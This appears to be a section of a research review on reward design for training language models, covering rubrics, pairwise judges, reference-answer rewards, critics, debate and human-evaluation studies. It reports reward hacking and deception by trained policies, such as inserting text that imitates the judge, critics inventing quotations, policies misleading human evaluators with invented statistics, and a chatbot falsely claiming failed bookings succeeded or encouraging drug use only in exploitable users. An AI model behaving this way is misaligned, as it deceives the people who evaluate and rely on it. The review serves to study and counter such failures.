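A fixed rubric can also become outdated as the policy changes. OnlineRubrics (2025) derives new criteria during training by comparing pairs of responses. *AMARIS* (2026) has a language model review the policy's progress and revise the rubric. The model can change only some of the criteria, and the rest are permanent. Its instructions are to use few criteria, limit the total reward, and avoid drastic changes while the policy is learning well. It also records lessons for later revisions, for example that a policy can exploit a criterion for wit by being sarcastic.

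Revising a rubric during training makes progress harder to monitor, because a higher score may only mean that the new criteria are easier. Comparing performance over time requires a separate, fixed rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed revising rubrics to fill in the criteria they found missing, but did not test this.

### Rubric Dropout

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the rubric as written but ignore a random part of it at each step. If a rubric has ten criteria and the dropout rate is 50 per cent, only five count towards the reward. The next time the prompt appears, the algorithm draws a different five. It scores all responses in a group on the same criteria, because GRPO compares their scores with each other.

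On average, 50 per cent dropout halves each response's lead over its group, and GRPO's standardisation cancels this change. The remaining effect is extra noise, which is largest for responses that depend on a single criterion. Suppose response A meets one criterion of weight 4, response B meets four criteria of weight 1, and half of the group meets each of these criteria. With the full rubric, these criteria give both responses a lead of 2 points. With dropout, the average lead is 1 point for both, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and 0.5 for B. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less reliable reward than a broadly better answer. Yang and colleagues present this explanation only as intuition.

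They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on RubricHub prompts, again with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the gold judge on two other question sets, HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. The table gives the gold scores of the 8-billion-parameter policies.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
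|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout reduced the decline late in training but did not prevent it. In science, the policy trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, about ten points above the average of either dropout policy over steps 400 to 600. A developer who can occasionally check the policy with a better judge would therefore gain more by stopping training at the right time than by using dropout alone. Dropout also helped smaller models in most cases, though the best rate varied and each condition had only one run. At 60 per cent dropout, the late medical score was half a point lower than without dropout.

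Repeated criteria weaken the method because, when two criteria express the same requirement, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so it removes the requirement half the time. It achieved a higher gold score than ordinary dropout in both fields and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses lowered the late medical score to 27.0, from 28.2 with an unchanged rubric, possibly because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

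The gold judge also scored responses against rubric criteria, so these results do not show whether dropout prevents the loss of accuracy and concision that judges without a rubric found.

### Designing questions and rubrics together

Some rubrics are poor because the question is too vague to have specific criteria. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks what testosterone level is safe for men. A simple rewrite of the question asked for the upper limit in a particular 2018 guideline. The resulting rubric required details from that guideline, and none of its six criteria distinguished between four sampled responses. Such a rubric provides no learning signal with GRPO.

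QUBRIC first collects answers from four strong language models and extracts their key points. It then writes a realistic scenario that requires one or two of these points. The testosterone question became a case in which a sports doctor reviews an Olympic powerlifter's unusually high test result. Of the 13 new criteria, 10 distinguished between the responses. The rewritten questions also limit answer length, which should reduce the reward for padding.

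A model writes the criteria by looking for content that a stronger model's response includes and the policy's response lacks. As far as possible, each criterion contains the knowledge needed to apply it. For example, "Explains that water expands when freezing because of hydrogen bonding" is easier to mark than "gives a scientifically accurate explanation". Finally, a filter keeps only questions on which the policy's pass rate is between 20 and 50 per cent.

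Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 such questions and tested it on Arena-Hard.

| Training | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.0 | 51.6 |
| Rubrics with the original questions | 68.6 | 51.2 |
| Questions reworded but no narrower | 67.1 | 51.6 |
| Scenarios without key points | 73.6 | 57.4 |
| QUBRIC without the filter | 69.7 | 56.1 |
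| QUBRIC | 76.5 | 58.9 |

Training with rubrics on the original questions lowered the score on hard prompts, and so did QUBRIC without the filter. The improvement therefore depended on both rewriting the questions and selecting those of suitable difficulty. As with Rubicon, the IFEval score fell slightly, from 84.0 to 82.3.

Arena-Hard relies on an LLM judge, which Liu and colleagues' policies learned to mislead. Misleading a judge is a harder way to explain a gain on MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories and has known answers. QUBRIC raised the MuSR score from 64.5 to 68.8 per cent, while rubrics with the original questions reached 64.7 per cent. Each figure comes from a single run.

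Better criteria did not remove differences between graders. Zhang and colleagues compared the verdicts of five LLM judges with human verdicts on 100 criteria. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrongly accepted 25 and wrongly rejected none, while Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly accepted 1 and wrongly rejected 13. The human annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

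## Training trials with comparisons, reference answers and critics

Besides rubrics, researchers have tried rewards that depend on a rival response, a known good answer, or a critic that looks for mistakes.

### Comparing responses from the same group

If a judge grades four cover letters out of 10 and gives each a 7, GRPO gets no training signal from the group, even if the judge's impressions of the letters differ slightly. To score a single letter, the judge has to place it on a scale that covers every possible letter, so rounding removes small differences. A judge that sees two letters side by side only has to decide which is better.

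| Letter | Impression | Score | Against B | Against C | Average over all three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.4 | 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 7.2 | 7 | – | +1 | +0.33 |
| C | 6.9 | 7 | −1 | – | −0.33 |
| D | 6.6 | 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, used such comparisons to train Chinese-language writing models at Alibaba. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm picks one at random as the opponent. To compare a response with the opponent, an LLM judge writes principles for the task, critiques both texts and scores each from 0 to 10. A response that outscores the opponent gets an advantage of +1, and any other response gets −1. Wins and losses roughly balance over many draws, so the algorithm doesn't standardise the rewards.

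Because the opponent comes from the current policy, the standard rises as the policy improves. Jia and colleagues considered using a good response from an earlier round instead, but the policy would soon have beaten it too easily. A random opponent can be unusually strong or weak, so that nearly every response gets the same reward. The algorithm therefore skips a prompt if wins and losses differ by more than 60 per cent of the group size. In a group of 16, that happens when at least 13 responses get the same verdict.

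Comparisons also have drawbacks. Two equally good letters still get different rewards, so noise can affect training as much as a real difference in quality. The reward also depends on which opponent a letter is given, since letter B wins against C but loses to A. Comparing every pair would remove this luck, but a group of 16 would need 120 comparisons instead of 15. Liu and colleagues' policy also learned to mislead a judge that compared every pair. The average reward stays near zero however good the policy becomes, so a developer needs a separate measure of progress.

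### Results for Writing-Zero

Jia and colleagues trained Writing-Zero by applying reinforcement learning with this method directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model. For comparison, they trained the same base model with GRPO and an ordinary reward model. They tested both on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and on their own set of 211 user requests.

| Policy | WritingBench | Own test |
|---|---|---|
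| Before training | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Ordinary reward model | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The policy trained with the ordinary reward model scored highest on WritingBench even though some of its responses had degenerated into gibberish. Explanations praising its own work took up 22 per cent of its average response, compared with 4 per cent for Writing-Zero. The researchers' own test ranks the two policies more plausibly, but its scores come from a reward model that they trained on preferences about the same requests.

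People compared a related model, Writing-R1, with two others on 166 requests. Writing-R1 started from a version already fine-tuned for writing. It won 47 comparisons with that starting model, lost 13 and tied 106. Against the same starting model trained with the ordinary reward model, it won 28, lost 18 and tied 120. The first result is clear, but the second could easily be due to chance.

The pairwise judge picked the preferred text in 57.5 per cent of creative-writing pairs and 54.8 per cent of everyday-writing pairs, compared with 64.7 and 62.8 per cent for the ordinary reward model. Here too, the less accurate judge produced the better policy. But the two training runs differed in both the judge and the algorithm, so they do not show how much the random opponent contributed.

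Side-by-side judging can also make reward hacking worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a policy trained on mathematics problems hacked the reward sooner when the judge compared solutions side by side than when it saw one at a time. The judge preferred solutions partly for reasons other than correctness.

### Using the probability of a reference answer

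If a prompt comes with a known good answer, the policy's own probabilities can supply the reward, so no judge is needed. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning, the algorithm inserts the reference answer after it, and the reward is the probability that the policy gives to that answer following that reasoning.

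If exactly one string of text is correct, this reward has the same expected value as checking the answer. A checker pays 1 for the reference and 0 for anything else, so

expected reward = Σ P(answer | question, reasoning) × (1 if the answer is the reference, otherwise 0) = P(reference | question, reasoning)

VeriFree rewards reasoning by the probability that the policy gives the reference answer after it. If that probability is 30 per cent, the reward is always 0.3, whereas a checker would grade one sampled answer and give a reward of either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness of sampling the answer. On MMLU-Pro, an exam benchmark covering many subjects, VeriFree raised the score of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 33.3 to 46.9 per cent, compared with 47.0 per cent for training with a separate grading model.

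Raw probabilities are much less useful as rewards when answers are long. If a proof has 300 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of one half, the whole proof has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹, so the reward is practically zero whether the reasoning is good or bad. Log-probabilities keep the differences on a manageable scale, and the same proof has a log-probability of about −208.

### The bound behind JEPO

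Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, built a method called JEPO on log-probabilities. The aim is to maximise log P(a), where a is the reference answer and P(a) is its probability averaged over all the reasoning c that the policy might write. The logarithm of an average is hard to estimate without bias from a few samples. Jensen's inequality provides a substitute. The logarithm curves downwards, so the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

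log P(a) = log E[P(a | c)] ≥ E[log P(a | c)]

where E is the average over the policy's reasoning. Each sampled piece of reasoning gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side, so training can raise this lower bound instead.

Suppose the reference answer has a probability of 0.9 after half of the policy's chains of reasoning and 0.1 after the other half. The average probability is 0.5, but the average logarithm corresponds to a probability of only 0.3. JEPO tightens the bound by averaging the probabilities of n samples before taking the logarithm.

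| Samples in each average | Bound | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.95 | 0.39 |
| 4 | −0.80 | 0.45 |
| No limit | −0.69 | 0.50 |

The gradient has two parts. The first reinforces reasoning that makes the reference more probable. With several samples, the credit for each is the log of the reference's average probability over all samples minus the log of its average over the other samples. If four samples give the reference probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first gets log(0.3/0.1), or +1.10, and each of the others gets −0.20. The second part trains the policy to write the reference after its own reasoning, as in ordinary imitation.

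Zhou and colleagues object that the imitation part of JEPO, at least in the one-sample version, has the same weight however bad the reasoning is. If the reasoning ends with seven apples and the reference answer is six, JEPO still trains the policy to write "six" next. VeriFree multiplies this part by the probability of the reference answer, so such a mismatch has little effect on training. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether JEPO's fixed weight causes poor reasoning, but Tang and colleagues found that a low weight on imitation worked best for short mathematical answers, and suspected that a high weight led the policy to memorise them.

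### Results on long proofs

Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on mathematical proofs, often several paragraphs long. At both sizes, JEPO made the test set's reference proofs more probable than ordinary fine-tuning on proofs did after the same number of passes through the data, and their probability levelled off at a higher level.

Tang and colleagues did not have the models write proofs to be graded, because even frontier models were poor at assessing them. The result shows that the policy learned to write reasoning that makes the known proof easier to predict, but it does not show that the policy can prove theorems. Much of the gain also came from imitation. When they removed the imitation part of the gradient, the 70-billion-parameter model improved much less and levelled off at a worse value.

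Another experiment shows that the probability of a reference answer can differ from correctness. It used mathematics problems for which a program could not check at least 40 per cent of the answers. Training on the program's verdicts raised accuracy on test problems but did not make the reference answers more probable, presumably because the policy expressed its correct answers differently. JEPO improved more slowly than this training when the program graded the answers, but did slightly better when an LLM judge reconsidered the answers the program had rejected. Using the program's reward for problems where at least one sampled answer passed, and JEPO for the rest, combined most of the advantages of the two methods.

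### When many answers are good

If the reference answer is 8/5 and the policy writes "1.6" with probability 0.6 and "8/5" with probability 0.3, it is right 90 per cent of the time but receives a reward of only 0.3. Training then pushes it towards the reference's notation. Tang and colleagues note that the proper reward would be the sum of the probabilities of all equivalent answers, but this is usually impractical because someone would first have to list them.

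*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, so one unlikely token affects the score less. If the policy gives a synonym for the first word a higher probability, the reference's token probabilities might be 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. Raising the first to 0.05 multiplies the product by five, but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, so the policy gets no reward if its reasoning doesn't raise the score.

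Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics, then tested it on seven benchmarks with known answers. The model averaged 53.6 per cent when trained with RLPR, 52.6 with a rule-based checker, and 52.0 with a method that uses a specially trained grading model. It averaged 49.4 with VeriFree, but that figure comes from Yu and colleagues' own rerun, because VeriFree's developers had published results only for other models.

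Averaging helps with synonyms but not with answers that differ in substance. Two excellent short stories on the same prompt may share no characters, plot or style. A policy trained to predict one of them gets little reward for reasoning that would lead to the other. Whoever chose the reference text, rather than the judge, now decides what counts as good.

### Training a model to grade against references

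A grading model can accept answers worded differently from the reference. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, estimated that simple rules could check only 60.3 per cent of the mathematics questions in their exam data and 45.4 per cent of those from a wider range of subjects. To grade the rest, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model judge whether a response's final step matched the reference. They collected 160,000 of its judgements on a policy's responses during reinforcement learning and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reproduce them. Because the policy was changing, the smaller model was trained on responses with the varied quality and untidy formatting it would later have to grade.

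They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy using either this grader or a rule that checked whether the response contained the reference text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics and on college questions from many subjects.

| Training questions | Mathematics: rule | Mathematics: grader | College: rule | College: grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
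| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

The rule rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference and can accept a response that lists several possible answers, which may be why training with it gave worse results as the data grew. Training with the grader kept improving the policy. However, the 72-billion-parameter model that taught the grader also marked the final tests, so exploiting a fault that both shared would raise the policy's test scores. The larger model's verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (above 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), which makes a large error of this kind less likely. Giving a judge the correct answer does not fully protect it, since Ackermann and colleagues' mathematics policy fooled a small judge that had it.

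The grader can handle differences in wording, but it still relies on the reference having the right content. The college questions were originally multiple-choice, so each had a definite answer. Grading a cover letter by whether it matches a reference would penalise a better letter that took a different approach.

### A critic that chooses what to check

Some open-ended responses consist of many claims that an external validator can check, but each check takes time or compute. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to choose which claim to check. A fully correct response has to pass every possible check, which is the same as passing the one it is most likely to fail. The critic therefore names a single likely mistake, and the validator decides whether it is one. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

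In the main trial, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote eight-sentence biographies. Before training, a biography contained about 22.5 correct facts and 12 false ones, so checking one fact at random would have found a mistake 35 per cent of the time. After training, 3 of about 27 facts were false, and the same check would have found a mistake 11 per cent of the time. The critic becomes more valuable as mistakes become rarer, because random checks then pass most biographies that still contain errors.

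The validator was FactScore, a tool that compares claims with Wikipedia. The table shows results for 50 people whose biographies were not part of training.

| Training method | Share of facts correct | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.653 | – |
| Reward model | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| *RLAC* | 0.889 | 76,800 |

FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the final scores, so any errors in it affect both. It also ignores how much a biography covers. In an experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, freezing the critic produced a slightly higher score than training it (0.825 against 0.817), but the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. The policy had learned which claims the frozen critic tended to question, while a critic that kept learning continued to find real mistakes.

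The method depends on the validator. When the researchers replaced its verdicts with random ones, the score fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. On programming tasks, where the critic proposes test cases, *RLAC* averaged 56.6 on a set of benchmarks and ran 192,000 tests during training. Training that ran all the available tests averaged 55.9 and ran 7.86 million.

The paper suggests that the approach would extend to stories. A critic could object that a character's change of heart is unconvincing, but no encyclopaedia or test suite could check that objection. The validator would therefore have to be another LLM judge, with the same weaknesses as any other.

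### Debate

In debate, the judge still makes the decision, but first reads an argument against each response. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, trained one Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy both to answer competition-style mathematics problems, as the solver, and to argue that the solutions are wrong, as the critic. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the criticism, then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. The judge stays fixed during training, and neither model is given the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure accuracy.

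| Training method | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Checked answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with checked answers. Without a critic, the reward kept rising after accuracy peaked, while accuracy fell and the judge became worse at recognising correct answers. With debate, accuracy stayed close to its peak. On a task without known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that keeps it near the peak is more useful than the two-point gain suggests.

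The policy trained without a critic learned to insert remarks that imitated the judge or an opposing critic. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained such remarks. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. In debate, these imitations did not appear, and the judge continued to check the mathematics step by step.

The critic also hacked the reward. In early experiments without a length limit, it wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by penalising critiques above a limit of between 50 and 150 words, although a critique within the limit may be too short to explain a subtle error. They think debate training would lead to judge hacking by default without such restrictions. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference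 because it was still rewarded for opposing them.

They also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its output to fewer than 50 words. The critic then produced made-up quotations and claims that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level of debate with the standard judge. A reply did not help with the standard judge.

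A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues suggests that the judge limits what a critic can contribute. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when it was rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when it was rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict.

The policy also took longer to reach its peak with debate, because half of each batch trained the critic and the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable.

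Wells and colleagues obtained a less favourable result in a 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues describe. The solver became more accurate, but the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. The policy had almost mastered its easier problems before training, which Kenton and colleagues believe is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. The two experiments also used different models, so it remains uncertain why their results differ.

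Both experiments used mathematics, where a valid objection can point to a particular wrong step. A critic can call any cover letter too formal or too casual, and no calculation shows whether the objection is fair. Kenton and colleagues warn that an LLM judge may be much worse at telling sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on such tasks. *RLAC* checks the critic's claim against an outside source, whereas in debate the judge has to decide whether the claim is right.

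## Studies with human evaluators after training

Most trials of rubrics, reasoning judges and critics made their final measurements with language models or answer keys. Human readers provide a different check, because the responses are meant for them and they don't share all the faults of an LLM judge. For example, the Llama policy that misled GPT-4.1 on creative writing would probably not have fooled many people.

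Human evaluations after training are rare mainly because they need many comparisons. If two policies are about equally good, measuring the win rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 comparisons, and to within three points about 1,100. Evaluating one training run at ten stages takes ten times as many. Disagreement between people also pulls win rates towards 50 per cent, which makes real differences harder to detect.

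### Over-optimisation as people see it

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) demonstrated over-optimisation with human evaluators two years before Gao and colleagues simulated it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using a reward model and PPO with a KL penalty. To evaluate each policy, labellers compared its summaries with those written by the original posters.

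With moderate training, a policy with 1.3 billion parameters won 61 per cent of these comparisons, and one with 6.7 billion won about 65 per cent even after a correction for its longer summaries. A model ten times the size of the smaller policy, trained only to imitate human summaries, won 43 per cent.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimise against a reward model by training a series of policies on an earlier version of theirs, with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers preferred the lightly optimised policies to the starting point. With more optimisation, their preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's prediction, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people liked. The rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' curves is therefore not just a result of using one model to evaluate another, although this evidence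 comes from a single reward model and a single task.

Summaries this short are also easy to check against the post, so people can judge them more reliably than they could a long report. But labellers in Ziegler and colleagues' earlier project had favoured summaries that copied text from the source, even though the researchers thought these summaries fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their labellers, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. Labelling the training set took thousands of hours.

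### Fresh labels for a changing policy

An obvious remedy for over-optimisation is to have people label what the policy writes now. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did this at Anthropic roughly once a week:

1. Train the best policy possible against the current reward model.
2. Have crowdworkers talk to it and choose the better of two responses at each turn.
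3. Add these choices to the earlier data, train a new reward model on everything, and use it to train a new policy.

Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, which would have made the new data less varied. The researchers therefore used several versions of the policy at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies, but these had also benefited from about 20 per cent more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore compared two policies with 52 billion parameters that differed only in the data used to train their reward models. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, divided equally between early models, best-of-n selection and policies from the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data.

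The experiment shows that labels on better responses are more useful than the same number of labels on responses from early models. It doesn't separate the effect of the weekly cycle from that of best-of-n selection, or show how many rounds would keep helping. Later rounds may help less, because good responses are harder to tell apart. The final reward model correctly ranked 74 per cent of pairs from the early models, 70 per cent of those from best-of-n selection and 67 per cent of those from the weekly cycle. Its predictions of how much the policies had improved also didn't match the crowdworkers' judgments.

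*RLHF Workflow* (2024) says repeated collection significantly improved both Claude and Llama 2, though outsiders lack full access to the data and training details. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming.

New labels can correct a reward model that has misjudged what people prefer, but not mistakes that people themselves make. Bai and colleagues' evaluation would not have revealed those mistakes, because crowdworkers supplied both the labels and the final judgments.

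### When people accept wrong answers

Researchers need tasks with known answers to detect evaluators' errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two such tasks to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In QuALITY, the policy reads a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it, and argues for its choice. In APPS, it writes a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

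The researchers used PPO to train policies with about 7 billion parameters on imperfect rewards. For QuALITY, they tried a general reward model trained on chatbot users' preferences and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For APPS, a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

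The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. On QuALITY, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. On APPS, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts. The last row of the table covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

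| | QuALITY, general reward | QuALITY, task-specific reward | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that people approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. Acceptance of wrong outputs rose by about 24 percentage points on QuALITY and 18 on APPS. The evaluators had not become lazier, since on QuALITY they used the full three minutes both times, and on APPS they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds against 540).

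Before training, the policy's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more consistent, and their invented statistics and selective quotations were more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the official ones.

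Human evaluation revealed the over-optimisation of the summaries because people's approval fell. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, reward and approval rose together, and only the answer key showed that the policy had not improved. When they trained policies on the official answers and tests instead, correctness improved and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. The effect therefore seems to have come from the imperfect reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

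People may still be able to judge such answers, since the answer key for QuALITY itself came from people, three to five per question, who had no time limit. More time, several opinions or both would presumably have exposed many of the errors, but each judgment would have cost more.

### Objections to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that major bugs made the original paper's training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They inspected the code and found that the QuALITY policy received only the first few hundred tokens of each story during training. GPT-4o judged this shortened text insufficient to answer the question in about 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward models received none of the story. The policy could seldom work out the right answer, and the reward models could not check it, so almost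 the only way for the policy to earn more reward was to write persuasively. When they reran the original training, the policy chose the same option, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

The researchers then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed close to 50 per cent, the level of guessing. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, so most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

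The original researchers replied that they left the information out by design, because people who evaluate long texts often cannot check everything either. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper never mentions these restrictions and presents its training as standard practice. The critics have the better case on this point, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not normally hide the story from the policy.

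The critique does not refute the human measurements, however. The evaluators could read the passage, and they accepted more wrong answers from the trained policy. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they can't say whether the remaining wrong answers in their own run had become more convincing. Even if those answers had, the higher accuracy might have outweighed the harm. In the original experiment, people accepted 47 per cent of wrong answers before training and 70 per cent afterwards. At those rates, the rise in accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent would reduce the share of all answers that were both wrong and accepted from about 24 to 20 per cent.

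The evidence from APPS is less affected, because the policy saw the whole problem about two-thirds of the time. But the 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged dense code, which could partly explain why people found it hard to read. Chandna and colleagues ran only small checks on this task and didn't retrain the policy.

On many open-ended tasks, the conditions that the critics call bugs may arise even when the code is correct. For example, a policy may be asked which of two business plans will succeed when neither it nor the judge can tell. The experiment is probably a better guide to such tasks than to reading comprehension, where the right answer is in the text.

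### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Feedback from a chatbot's users can mislead a developer more easily than feedback from paid evaluators, because the chatbot has information about each user and can adapt to them. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this in a simulation where language models played the users and no real people took part. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

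In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool's output, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings if it encouraged them.

Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers made only 2 per cent of the therapy users exploitable. The policy learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. The table uses invented rates of positive feedback to show why training favours this behaviour.

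| Policy | Ordinary users (98%) | Exploitable users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encouragement only for exploitable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

The targeted policy earns the highest reward, but average satisfaction rises by only 1.4 points, so the average would not look suspicious. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) also show no difference between the targeted policy and the original model.

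Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the policy replaced false claims about bookings with another form of deception, in which it tried to talk users out of travelling.

The main objection is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made some simulated users exploitable, and their descriptions of those users hinted at gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues reply that the result also held without such explicit hints, and that only a small minority of real users would need to give exploitable feedback. They did not test real users because repeated deployment would have been costly and possibly unethical. They also cited Wen and colleagues'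 study as supporting evidence from real people, but critics have since weakened that support, including Carroll, who worked on the simulation. He and his co-authors still consider the general risk real, and they distinguish users' feedback from that of paid annotators. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o provides some evidence from real users.

### Evidence from newer models

Neither the summarisation experiment nor the study of misled evaluators appears to have a published replication with human evaluators and current models. The rerun with Llama 3.1 comes closest, but it measured only accuracy. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern, in which satisfaction ratings and misleading language both rose after RLHF. More than 80 per cent of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48 per cent increase. In a test based on a marketplace, the same training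 also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results don't establish that anyone believed the misleading claims.

The human comparisons in *Writing-Zero* and *Rubric Curriculum RL* included recent policies trained with automatic judges. Evaluators chose which text they preferred, so the comparisons could detect a policy that people liked less but not one that had learned to hide its mistakes.

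### Help for human evaluators

If evaluators fail because they lack time, software could direct their attention to likely mistakes. Wen and colleagues list projects that use a language model to assist evaluators by criticising a response, breaking a task into smaller parts, writing test cases, or arguing against another model. They note that only one of these projects, by Saunders and colleagues in 2022, tested its method on subtle, misleading errors. The others do not show whether assistance would help with the kind of output that Wen and colleagues' policies learned to produce.

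Results for debate have varied. Parrish and colleagues concluded in 2022 that two turns of debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues concluded in 2024 that debate between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. In the later study, judges could not read the story being debated, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. A similar tool would have exposed many of the invented quotations in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but not the real ones that were chosen selectively.

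Automatic detectors also need testing on errors that arise in training. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had tested the method on a model deliberately trained to write faulty code, and it identified that code almost perfectly (99.3 on a scale where 50 is chance). It did little better than chance on the programs that had misled the student evaluators.

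## What developers report from production training

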